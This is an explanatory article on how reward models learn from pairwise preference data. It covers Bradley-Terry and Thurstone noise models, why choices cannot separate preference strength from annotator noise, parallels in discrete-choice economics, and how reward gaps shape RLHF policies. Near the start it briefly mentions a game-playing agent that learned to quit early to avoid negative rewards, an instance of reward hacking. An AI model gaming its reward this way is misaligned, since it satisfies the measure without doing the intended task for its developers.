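# Preference strength, annotator confidence and exaggeration in reward models trained on pairwise comparisons

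## What does a reward model learn from pairwise comparisons?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score for how good people would find the response. It learns to score responses from many comparisons, in each of which an annotator, usually a person but sometimes another AI model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then use the reward model to train a language model to produce responses that score higher.

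A pairwise comparison records which response an annotator prefers, but not by how much. An annotator who finds one answer slightly clearer clicks the same button as one who finds it much better. Yet the trained reward model's scores might differ by 0.3 for one pair and 4 for another. These differences come from a formula that statisticians developed decades before language models existed, and they measure how much people prefer one response only if certain assumptions about annotators hold.

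### From picks to scores

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the technique into three steps. Developers train a language model that can follow users' questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model. They learn the reward from preferences because nobody knows how to write it down directly. Hand-written reward functions tend to have loopholes, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). For example, one game-playing agent learned to quit early to avoid negative rewards. A formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone would be even harder to write.

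Annotators can score responses out of ten, but not very reliably. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, argues for comparisons on the grounds that an annotator may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two responses is more accurate.

The reward model itself is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a single number. Write r(A) for the reward of response A, and D for the reward gap r(A) − r(B). The standard assumption links the gap to the chance that an annotator picks A:

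P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid, or logistic function, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of about 2.2 gives 90%. This is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952 in *Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs*. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to a 1928 paper by Zermelo on rating chess players, and says that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently.

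Training then looks for scores that make the annotators' actual picks as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the model scores the chosen response 2.2 higher than the other, the loss is about 0.1. The loss is 0.69 at a tie and 2.3 if the chosen response scores 2.2 lower. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability the model gave to the other response, so a choice the model rated unlikely moves the scores much more than one it rated likely. This is logistic regression on score differences.

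Suppose annotators compare A and B ten times and pick A nine times. The total loss is lowest when sigmoid(D) = 0.9, so the best reward gap D is log 9, or about 2.2. If the picks split five-five, the best gap is zero. If all ten picks go to A, there is no best gap, because the loss keeps falling as D grows. The model therefore learns the size of the gap from how consistently annotators pick A, without any data on how much better A is.

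Only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt are meaningful. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves each difference r(A) − r(B), and so every predicted probability, unchanged. The added amount can vary from prompt to prompt, so a score of 7 for a poem and 3 for a piece of code do not show that the poem is the better response.

### Where the formula comes from

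The idea that each choice reflects a noisy inner comparison predates the 1952 paper. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone noted that an observer who compares the same two weights or handwriting samples on different occasions does not always give the same answer. He concluded that the inner reaction to each item fluctuates around a most common value. The observer picks the item that produces the stronger reaction at that moment, and the proportion of times each item is picked gives the distance between the two on a psychological scale.

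Economists later called this kind of account a random utility model, and with one choice of noise it yields Bradley-Terry exactly. Suppose the annotator's impression of A is its value plus an error, r(A) + e(A), and likewise for B, and that the annotator picks the larger sum. Let the errors be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, whose width is a number T. Then the chance that the impression of A falls below some level x is

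F(x) = exp(−a · e^(−x/T)), with a = e^(r(A)/T)

and the same expression holds for B with b = e^(r(B)/T). A wins when B's impression falls below whatever level A's impression happens to take. So take the probability density of A's impression at x, multiply it by the chance that B's lies below x, and add up over all x:

P(A over B) = ∫ (a/T) · e^(−x/T) · exp(−(a + b) · e^(−x/T)) dx = a / (a + b)

The last step works because the expression under the integral is a/(a + b) times another Gumbel density, and every density integrates to 1. Dividing the top and bottom of a/(a + b) by a gives 1 / (1 + e^(−D/T)), which is sigmoid(D/T), the formula above when T = 1. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives a shorter derivation for RLHF, using the fact that the difference between two independent Gumbel variables of equal width follows a logistic distribution.

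Bradley-Terry assumes Gumbel noise, whereas Thurstone's model assumes normal noise. One rationale for the Gumbel assumption, which Hamilton and colleagues credit to Thompson and Singh (1967), treats a sensation as the result of many small stimuli. If the sensation follows their average, the noise tends toward a normal distribution, which gives Thurstone's model. If it follows the strongest stimulus, the noise tends toward a Gumbel distribution for many common kinds of stimulus, which gives Bradley-Terry. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit almost identically in practice. They also list more than a dozen other derivations of Bradley-Terry, several of which involve no inner noise. A good fit to choice data is therefore weak evidence about an annotator's mental process.

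The derivation also doesn't specify what the noise is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) treats it as the reason one decision maker may answer differently when shown the same pair again. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats it as a bias that differs between annotators, so the probability in the formula comes from drawing an annotator at random. A 90% probability means that one person would give the same answer nine times out of ten on the first reading, and that nine out of ten people would give that answer on the second. Thurstone distinguished these cases. His law applied first to a single observer who judged each pair many times. Extending it to a group in which everyone judged each pair once required an extra assumption, which Thurstone thought safe as long as the group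 was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices. People who rate chatbot answers on politics, or on how blunt a reply should be, may well be split in this way.

### Temperature

The width T of the noise has a name borrowed from physics, temperature. Its inverse, 1/T, is the rationality coefficient. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use temperature to make simulated annotators more or less careful, with the formula

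P(A over B) = sigmoid(D/T)

As T approaches zero, the annotator always picks the response with the higher reward, however small the gap. As T grows without limit, the annotator becomes equally likely to pick either response. If an annotator gets a pair right 90% of the time at T = 1, the reward gap D is about 2.2. At T = 2, D/T is 1.1, and the annotator gets the pair right only 75% of the time. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds, which here fall from 9:1 to 3:1.

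| Reward gap D | Chance of picking the better response, T = 1 | Same, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 62% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 75% |
| 4.4 | 99% | 90% |

The 90% entries are in different rows because an annotator at T = 2 needs twice the gap to choose as predictably as one at T = 1.

Standard practice omits T. The formula and loss in Lambert's textbook contain only the score difference, which amounts to setting T = 1 for every annotator and every pair, and Kaufmann and colleagues likewise describe a rationality coefficient of 1 as the usual assumption. Nobody measures this value. If the real temperature is different, the gap that the model learns is an estimate of D/T instead of D. This would only change the units if all annotators shared one temperature, since choices alone do not fix the reward scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*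 requires all the biases to share one width in its derivation, but there is little reason to expect that of a careful specialist and a tired crowdworker.

This concern dates back to the 1920s. Makers of school grading scales assumed that two differences are equal if judges notice them equally often. Thurstone, in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, showed that this holds only when the specimens are equally ambiguous. He thought equal ambiguity was plausible for lifted weights but unlikely for English compositions, which are much more similar to chatbot responses.

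### Five things that are easy to confuse

Much of the confusion about reward gaps comes from using one word, usually "confidence" or "strength", for several different quantities.

Preference strength is how much better one option is than another for the person judging. A train passenger who would pay five dollars extra for a window seat prefers it more strongly than a passenger who would pay ten cents.

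Choice consistency is how reliably the same person picks the same option when asked again. A commuter who buys tea instead of equally priced coffee on nine mornings out of ten is fairly consistent. Consistency is not a reliable measure of how strong a preference is. Someone offered two identical tickets, one of them ten cents cheaper, will take the cheaper one every time while hardly caring. Someone who must avoid caffeine cares a great deal which of two unmarked cups holds the decaf, but may still choose wrongly a third of the time if they can only go by smell.

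Agreement is how often different people give the same answer. People can disagree even when each is perfectly consistent, as when seven colleagues always want the office window open and three always want it shut. Published figures about annotators often measure agreement. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that those who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how often each contractor would have repeated their own answer.

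Stated confidence is how certain a person says they are, as when a driver says, "I'm ninety percent sure this is the turn." If the driver is right only six times in ten when saying this, the driver is overconfident. Confidence also differs from preference strength, since a buyer can be completely certain of preferring the cheaper of two tickets even when that preference is worth only ten cents.

Exaggeration is reporting a stronger preference than one has, out of habit or to gain influence. For example, someone who mildly prefers thrillers exaggerates if they call all comedies unbearable when their household votes on a film.

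Annotators who only choose between A and B can't state their confidence or exaggerate. They can do both when the form asks for a grade or a percentage. Their choices reflect a mixture of how consistently each annotator chooses and how much annotators agree with one another. Training with T = 1 turns this mixture into a reward gap that looks like preference strength.

### One judgment per pair

Thurstone assumed that an observer would judge each pair often enough to yield a proportion. Preference datasets for language models rarely allow this. MultiPref is an exception, with 10,461 response pairs and four annotations for each, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning preference strength, trained on MultiPref but kept only one randomly chosen annotation per pair "to simulate typical RLHF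 data collection." *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two labels per comparison and discarded most of the data from one of its sources because most pairs had only one label. Even MultiPref's four annotations only sample agreement between annotators and do not show whether any one annotator would choose the same way twice.

Cost is the most likely reason for collecting only one judgment per pair. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at around $500,000. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that one human comparison of text summaries costs $0.67, against $0.06 for a label from an AI model, not counting the cost of training annotators. At the human price, $67,000 buys one judgment on each of 100,000 pairs or ten judgments on each of 10,000. The loss works without repeats, so a team that mainly wants the model to pick winners has little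 reason to pay for them when it could cover ten times as many pairs. Teams also discard some of the information they collect. Annotators often use a graded scale to record how much better one response is, but Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook that almost everyone reduces those answers to chosen and rejected before training.

When each pair is judged only once, there is no proportion, such as nine out of ten, from which to calculate the gap. A single pick for A is like ten out of ten, so the loss for that pair keeps falling as the gap widens. In the classical setting, where chess players meet many opponents, estimates stay finite because no group of players wins every game against the rest. A response that appears in one comparison and wins it has no losses to limit its score, so if each response had a separate score, that score would grow without bound. Reward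 models avoid this because one network scores every response, so widening the gap for one pair also moves the scores of similar responses, including some that lost. Developers also commonly stop after a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting. The gap for any one pair is therefore an estimate of how predictably annotators chose among pairs that the network treats as similar, nearly all of which were judged only once.

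## Why can't choices alone show how strong a preference is?

How often annotators pick A over B depends on both the reward gap and the noise in their choices, and more judgments of the same kind don't separate the two. With a thousand judgments on every pair, a developer would know almost exactly how often annotators pick A, but still not how much better A is.

### Only the ratio of gap to noise shows up in choices

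Suppose one annotator prefers A to B by D = 1 and has a temperature of T = 0.5, while another prefers A by D = 4 and has a temperature of T = 2. D/T is 2 for both, so each picks A 88% of the time, even though the second annotator's preference is four times as strong. More generally, multiplying an annotator's temperature and all their rewards by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged. D and T are therefore not separately identifiable, because many combinations of the two fit even unlimited choices equally well.

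The ambiguity can also put preferences in the wrong order. Suppose the second annotator's gap is 2 instead of 4, with the temperature still at 2, so this annotator picks A only 73% of the time. Fitting each person's choices with the usual assumption of T = 1 gives a gap of 2 for the first annotator and 1 for the second, when the true gaps are 1 and 2.

*Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides on choice models from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, sets the equivalent of 1/T to 1 for this reason, and warns that "not identifiable" does not mean "not existing". Setting T = 1 lets the fitting procedure reach a definite answer, but it doesn't change how noisy the annotators are.

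The same ambiguity arises outside RLHF. *Preselection Bandits* (Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2020) studies a system that shortlists options for a user, as a search engine does, and learns from what the user picks. Each option has a utility v. A single exponent, called the degree of preciseness, controls how reliably the user finds the best option and corresponds to 1/T. Squaring every utility and halving the exponent leaves the probability of each choice unchanged. Bengs and Hüllermeier therefore assume a value for the exponent and estimate the utilities given that value.

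If every annotator and every pair shared one temperature, the ambiguity would only be a matter of units, but noise can also vary from prompt to prompt. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) give each prompt its own noise level and point out that the ambiguity then applies to each prompt separately. If we double both the rewards and the noise for a sonnet request but change nothing for a question about the capital of Peru, the model predicts exactly the same choices. Each prompt's scores therefore have an arbitrary unit as well as an arbitrary zero, so gaps of 2 on the sonnet and the geography question may not reflect equally strong preferences.

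### Choices that are nearly always the same

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two pairs of responses. In one pair, the responses are identical except for an obvious spelling error in one of them. In the other, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously incorrect medical advice. Annotators would pick the better response nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important, even though the second matters far more.

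A random utility model can explain this example if the noise differs between the pairs. Two responses that share every sentence but one also share most of what an annotator might misjudge. Someone who overrates the tone of one overrates the other by the same amount, and the errors cancel. The noise in the spelling comparison is therefore close to zero, so even a tiny gap in utility produces near-certain choices. Two separately written medical answers have less in common, so it takes a larger gap to make the choices as consistent. Bradley-Terry rules out this explanation because it assumes independent errors with equal spread, and it therefore assigns both pairs the same gap.

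The example also assumes that annotators recognize the dangerous advice. Annotators without medical training might miss it and judge the answers by fluency instead. If they then picked each answer half the time, the fitted gap between the answers would be zero, even though this difference is one of the most important in the dataset.

Even when two near-certain choices differ in frequency, the difference is hard to measure. A 99% choice corresponds to D/T of 4.6 and a 99.9% choice to 6.9, a large difference on the reward scale. But in 100 judgments, the 99.9% pair has a 90% chance of a unanimous result, and the 99% pair has a 37% chance. Random errors make this worse. Kaufmann and colleagues note that some models assume annotators err with a fixed probability on every question. If an annotator clicks at random on 2% of questions, the better response can't win more than 99% of the time, and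 a plain Bradley-Terry fit to the frequencies can't give a gap above 4.6, whether the worse response contains a typo or recommends a lethal dose.

A perfectly consistent annotator's choices show only the order of the options. Under this formula, the size of the gap between two responses can be inferred only from how often people pick the worse one, so more careful annotators can reveal less about preference strength.

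For such an annotator the best-fitting gap is infinite, so the training procedure determines what finite number the developer ends up with. Suppose training adjusts a single gap on its own, starting from zero, in small steps proportional to the gradient of the loss. The gradient pushes the gap up at a rate of 1/(1 + e^D), which shrinks as D grows. Write t for the amount of training, meaning the number of steps times the step size. The gap then satisfies

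D + e^D = t + 1

The gap is about 2.2 at t = 10, 4.6 at t = 100 and 6.9 at t = 1,000, so each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3. The equation has no term for how strong the annotators' preferences were.

Developers can also add a penalty on large gaps, a form of regularization. With a penalty of (c/2)·D² on the same isolated pair, the gap settles where

1/(1 + e^D) = c·D

Setting c to 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 gives gaps of 1.6, 3.4 and 5.2, so choosing c to prevent overfitting also determines how strong a unanimous preference appears. Gaps in a real reward model are less arbitrary because all pairs share one network. But when annotators never disagree about a kind of difference, such as obvious typos, the data does little to limit the gap.

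### Strength borrowed from other pairs

With only one judgment per pair, standard RLHF relies entirely on generalization between comparisons to learn preference strength, as *ResponseRank* points out.

Generalization can produce a number even when each pair is judged only once. Suppose 1,000 pairs come from 1,000 prompts, the two responses in each pair differ mainly in how warm their tone is, and annotators choose the warmer one 700 times. A network that represents warmth as a single feature will fit these data best by giving the warmer response an advantage of log(7/3), or about 0.85. In effect, the network has treated the 1,000 pairs as repeats of one comparison.

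That 0.85 has several possible explanations. Annotators may have slightly preferred warmth on every prompt. They may instead have strongly preferred it on the 70% of prompts asking for personal advice and strongly disliked it on the 30% asking for a bug fix. Or 70% of annotators may prefer warmth on every prompt and the other 30% on none. In the second case, a network that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart would learn large gaps in opposite directions. If it can't, because the relevant feature is rare or the training is short, it learns a small gap on every prompt. The apparent strength of a preference thus depends partly on which distinctions the network has learned to make. In the third case, the network can't learn the distinction from the prompt and responses, because the difference is between annotators.

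### What chains of comparisons can show

Comparisons that share a response are more informative than isolated ones. *ResponseRank* gives the example of someone who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These choices don't show which preference is stronger, because the two pairs have no fruit in common.

Suppose annotators compare three answers to a medical question: a correct answer, the same answer with a typo, and a dangerous answer. They always pick the correct answer over the other two, and the answer with the typo over the dangerous one. The answer with the typo lies between the others, so the gap from correct to dangerous must be larger than the gap from correct to typo. We can infer this without choice frequencies or any assumption about noise. But the choices don't show how much larger the gap is, or whether the answer with the typo is closer to the correct answer or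 to the dangerous one.

We can infer more from choice frequencies if the temperature T is constant along the chain. If annotators pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each gap is 1 in units of T. The gap from A to C must then be 2, which predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Equivalently, the odds multiply along the chain. Gaps can also be subtracted. *ResponseRank* notes that if A is strongly preferred to C but only weakly to B, then B must be better than C.

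Chains can also measure gaps that are too large to measure directly. If A is better than Z by 8 units of T, A wins 99.97% of direct comparisons, and a thousand judgments will most likely contain no win for Z. Suppose instead that seven intermediate responses divide the distance into eight steps of 1. Collecting 125 judgments on each step gives an estimate of the whole gap with a standard error of about 0.6. Choice data could in principle distinguish a typo from dangerous advice this way, even when both lose almost every time, but someone would have to write answers of intermediate quality and collect judgments on each neighboring pair.

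Ordinary preference data contain few such chains. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so no sequence of comparisons leads from a typo in a recipe to a wrong dose in a medical answer. There is often no chain within a prompt either. In the training data that Khorasani and colleagues use, most prompts have only one distinct pair of responses. The network then links comparisons through similarities it has learned, and errors in those similarities become errors in the reward gaps.

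### The case for choice frequency

There is a serious argument for measuring preference strength by choice frequency. Gustav Fechner, who founded the experimental study of sensation in the nineteenth century, treated the smallest difference that people could reliably notice as a unit of sensation. Thurstone extended the approach to qualities with no physical measure. In this tradition, the unit of the psychological scale comes from how often people can tell two things apart. If people detect a typo and a medical error equally often, both are equally far from the correct text on that scale. On this view, Whitfill and Slocum are asking about a different quantity, how much the difference matters.

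Frequencies also have practical advantages. Annotators don't have to judge how much they care or agree on what "much better" means. Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that earlier researchers avoided direct ratings of strength because they feared noise, poor calibration and extra mental effort. And if a reward model is only meant to predict which of two responses people will pick, D/T is all it has to estimate.

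Choice probabilities can show how strong a preference is if the noise is known. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) restates a 2023 result by Skalse and colleagues for comparisons of whole sequences of events. The sigmoid gives a different probability for each reward gap, so anyone who knows the temperature and the exact choice probabilities can recover the difference in total reward between any two sequences. This fixes the scores except for a constant added to all of them. The same reasoning applies to pairs of responses, but it assumes that the noise distribution has a known and constant width.

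The shape of the noise distribution matters mainly when choices are lopsided. The table shows the gap each choice frequency implies under Bradley-Terry's logistic noise and Thurstone's normal noise, with each column scaled so that a 75% frequency implies a gap of 1.

| How often annotators pick A | Gap, logistic noise | Gap, normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.2 | 3.4 |
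| 99.9% | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 99.99% | 8.4 | 5.5 |

The two columns almost agree up to 90%, which helps explain why the two models usually fit data about equally well. At 99.99%, logistic noise implies a gap 50% larger than normal noise does. Very few datasets could show which model is right at that level, so the estimated sizes of the largest gaps depend on an assumption that is nearly impossible to check.

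Whitfill and Slocum tried to check whether the noise in judgments is logistic, as Bradley-Terry assumes. They asked five annotators how much they would pay for the better response in each of more than 25,000 pairs and plotted the amounts. The distribution had a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve, which they count as evidence against Bradley-Terry. This evidence is weak, because Bradley-Terry requires a logistic distribution only for the noise in repeated judgments of one pair. The model doesn't specify how preference gaps vary from pair to pair, and a plot that pools thousands of different pairs mostly reflects that variation. If many of the pairs differed only trivially, the plot would have a sharp peak at zero even if the noise were logistic.

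Constant noise across items is easier to test, because it implies that the odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A should beat C 88% of the time. If A beats C 95% of the time instead, no set of scores with one temperature fits all three results. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) summarizes a related result that the psychologist Duncan Luce proved in 1959. He showed that a logit model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options, can generate any behavior in which the relative probabilities of two options don't depend on the other options available. A developer with enough repeated judgments could therefore test whether one reward scale describes the choices. The spelling example suggests that choices between near-identical responses would fail this test.

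Passing the test would still not show that equal gaps are equally important. Suppose three options in Bengs and Hüllermeier's version of the model have utilities of 4, 2 and 1, with the exponent set to 1. The first beats the second 67% of the time, and the second beats the third equally often, because only the ratio of utilities matters. A reward model uses the logarithm of these utilities, so both steps have a gap of 0.69. Bengs and Hüllermeier average the utilities themselves when they calculate how good a shortlist is, so on their scale the first step is worth 2 and the second is worth 1. Both scales give the same choice probabilities, so deciding which one measures strength takes an argument from outside the choice data.

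### Scale and taste in economics

Discrete-choice economists have long examined the remaining condition, equal noise across people. They study decisions such as which train route a traveler takes, given each route's price, travel time and number of changes. They estimate how much weight people put on each attribute, which they call "taste". They call the inverse of the noise "scale", which corresponds to 1/T.

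Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* (2012), explain why scale and taste are confounded. Scale multiplies every taste weight in the formula, so the estimates are always products of the two. Researchers often report that they have normalized scale to 1, which Hess and Rose regard as another way of saying that only the product can be estimated.

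Economists can still compare groups, and Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a widely used test for this in 1993. Suppose one group of travelers has estimated weights of −0.04 per minute and −0.20 per dollar, and another has −0.08 and −0.40. The second group may care twice as much about both time and money, or it may have the same tastes and half the noise. Because both weights differ by the same factor, the researcher can't reject the hypothesis that only the noise differs. Either way, both groups value time at 20 cents a minute. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) shows that scale cancels out of any such ratio.

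Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated one group that weighed the options and another that chose at random, and repeated the simulation 5,000 times. They found that an analyst who lets the noise level differ between the groups may wrongly conclude that both have the same preferences, because random choices produce weights near zero and any set of weights comes close to zero when multiplied by a small enough scale. In a real survey of 318 people about ways to compensate for damage to marine wildlife, they identified 68 who appeared to have answered at random. In a preference dataset, an annotator who clicks without reading is likewise indistinguishable from one who has strong preferences and a very high temperature.

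Other researchers tried to estimate how scale varies from person to person without any outside information. Some had argued that much of what looks like variation in taste is only variation in scale, meaning that some consumers choose more randomly than others. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig et al., 2010) introduced a model that allows for both kinds of variation and compared it with simpler ones on ten datasets. Hess and Rose replied that a better fit doesn't show that such a model has separated taste from scale. Multiplying a random scale by random tastes makes the distribution of weights more flexible, which tends to improve the fit whatever the source of the variation.

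Hess and Train (2017) argue in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* that the many published claims to have measured variation in scale are incorrect. In their example, households choose appliances, and the weights they place on rebates and on cheap financing have a correlation of 0.3 across people. Some people may respond strongly to any financial incentive, which raises the correlation. Others may dislike borrowing and therefore want rebates, which lowers it. Variation in noise also raises it, because people whose choices are less noisy have larger weights on everything. The data contain only the total of 0.3, so no analysis of the choices can divide it among these causes. Similarly, choices alone can't show whether an annotator whose fitted gaps are all large is careful or has strong preferences.

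Hess gives an example in which the interpretation of choices depends on assuming equal noise. Richer travelers pay more to save time. This can be modeled as their caring less about money or as their caring more about time and convenience. Both models can imply the same trade-offs, with utilities that differ only by a factor that depends on income. If the noise can also vary with income, choices can't distinguish between the two models.

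### The need for a known reference

Economists have an advantage over people who train reward models because the options they study have prices. Hess notes that a researcher can fix the weight on cost at −1 and estimate the scale instead, so that all the other weights are expressed in money. In the train example, both groups would value saving 10 minutes at two dollars, however noisy their choices. A chatbot response normally has no attribute whose value the developer knows in advance, so the developer can't fix a weight in the same way.

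Information beyond the choices themselves can help show how strong a preference is. Hess and Rose accept that researchers may be able to separate scale from taste if they measure something besides choices. Their criticism also excludes studies that link scale to an observable feature of the person or task, although variation in taste can still distort those estimates. For RLHF, Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that estimating the rationality coefficient requires a calibration reward function, which means a task whose rewards the researcher already knows. They cite Bengs and Hüllermeier for the underlying ambiguity.

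*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes such a calibration. The researchers give a person a known reward function, ask for feedback based on it, and choose the rationality coefficient that makes this feedback most probable. Suppose the rules of a task make A better than B by 3 points, and the person picks A 82% of the time. That rate implies that D/T is about 1.5, so with a reward gap D of 3, the temperature T is about 2. The researchers can then use this temperature to convert the person's other choices into reward gaps. Known margins between responses can be used in a similar way.

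The conversion is only valid if the person is as noisy in the real task as in the calibration task. An annotator who applies a points system accurately may still be inconsistent when judging whether a condolence letter sounds sincere. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* says it chose a separate calibration phase for simplicity over practicality, and suggests estimating the coefficient from the real task instead, by averaging over possible reward functions. That average requires an assumption about which reward functions are likely. The choices fit large rewards with high noise just as well as small rewards with low noise, so this assumption would determine the size of the estimated gaps.

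## When does the size of reward gaps matter?

A reward model whose gaps are badly wrong can still be useful if it ranks responses correctly. Suppose a developer samples three answers to a question and shows the user the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same pick as scores of 1, 2 and 300. The size of the gaps matters when the scores determine how far training moves a model, or which of two improvements is given up for the other.

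### When order is enough

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that a reward model only needs to be order-consistent, meaning that it ranks any two prompt-response pairs the same way as the true reward does. Tripling or cubing every true reward, for example, would preserve the ranking. Its reasoning is that developers use reward models to find good responses, and the best response stays the best under any transformation that preserves the ranking. A Bradley-Terry model is also trained to predict how often annotators pick each response, which may be a harder problem.

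The paper therefore proposes a simpler training method. It separates the two responses in each comparison, labels the winner 1 and the loser 0, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the prompt and a single response. The classifier's log-odds serve as the reward. A response that would beat 80% of randomly drawn rivals gets a reward of log 4, or about 1.4. Developers can use any off-the-shelf classifier, including those based on decision trees.

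The paper compared one Bradley-Terry model with two classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models, two datasets, three ways of sampling responses, six noise levels, four dataset sizes and five random seeds. Existing reward models labelled the pairs in place of human annotators, at temperatures from 0.1 to 2, which made 5% to 38% of the labels wrong. Each trained reward model then picked the response it scored highest out of 500. The classifiers generally picked better responses and were less affected by noisy labels, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

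These results are good evidence that best-of-n sampling doesn't need Bradley-Terry. They provide little evidence about reinforcement learning, which the paper avoided because fine-tuning a language model for every run would have taken too many resources. Even in best-of-n sampling, order is enough only if the reward model gets it right, and real reward models make mistakes. Ranking a dangerous answer above a safe one does more harm than swapping two good answers, so a developer who can't eliminate every error needs to know which pairs have large gaps.

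### How the reward scale enters policy training

Reinforcement learning changes how likely the language model, here called the policy, is to produce each response. In standard RLHF, the policy maximizes its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is beta times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, give the policy that maximizes this objective:

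policy(A) = reference(A) · e^(r(A)/beta) / Z

Here Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all responses to the prompt add up to 1. Dividing the formula for A by the one for B removes Z:

policy(A) / policy(B) = [reference(A) / reference(B)] · e^(D/beta)

Suppose A and B are the only two responses and the reference model produces them equally often. With a reward gap of 1 and a beta of 0.5, the odds of A become e² to 1, so the policy produces A 88% of the time. With a gap of 2, it produces A 98% of the time. Halving beta instead of doubling the gap would have the same effect, because only the ratio of the gap to beta matters.

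This is the formula for a noisy annotator, with beta in place of temperature. If the reward model has learned D/T exactly, a policy trained with a beta of 1 will produce A as often as annotators picked it. A beta of 0.5 squares the odds, so a 9:1 preference among annotators becomes 81:1 in the policy.

If every gap is twice as large as it should be, developers can compensate by doubling beta, and they may do so without noticing while tuning it. Changing beta can't correct errors that differ from gap to gap. For example, suppose the reference model produces three responses equally often, their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and beta is 1. The policy then produces them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If the second reward is 1.9 instead of 1, the order is unchanged but the shares become 49%, 44% and 7%.

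As beta approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest reward, so only the order of the rewards matters again. A small beta is risky when the reward is learned. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kinds of responses on which the reward model is accurate. They drop the penalty only because they train on math problems, where a program checks the answers.

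### Trade-offs between prompts

In the formula above, each prompt has its own solution, so improving a poem doesn't make medical advice worse. A real language model uses the same weights for every prompt, and an update that improves one answer can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such conflicts in a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They tracked 100 validation examples. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these increases may not reflect worse answers, since a model that improves should have a higher loss on any comparison where the annotator picked the worse response.

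Counting wins can favor the worse model when each model is better on different prompts. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one model corrects a critical medical error, and another gives slightly better answers to two other prompts. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and the other improvements 0.2 each, the first model is far better.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that learns only which of two responses is better can select the developer's most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of feasible models.

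The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and Model 2 writes the better poem. Two developers agree on which answer and which poem are better, but one cares more about the medical question and prefers Model 1, while the other cares more about the poem and prefers Model 2. Their comparison data are identical, however many comparisons they make. An algorithm that receives identical data must return the same model to both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them.

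The theorem concerns a single preference, which Whitfill and Slocum interpret as the developer's, so the problem remains even if all annotators agree. It also covers any feasible set, including the awkward one used in the proof. If a language model could give the best answer to every prompt, ranking the responses to each prompt would be enough to find that model. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often real training forces a choice between better answers to different prompts, or how much a wrong choice matters.

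The theorem also assumes that comparisons are free of error. Noisy choices contain some information about the size of a gap relative to the noise, and the theorem doesn't rule out using it. It doesn't cover direct comparisons between whole models either, which would show which model the developer prefers. But Whitfill and Slocum suggest that an annotator might take weeks to decide between two chatbots. They propose instead asking how much money each improvement is worth.

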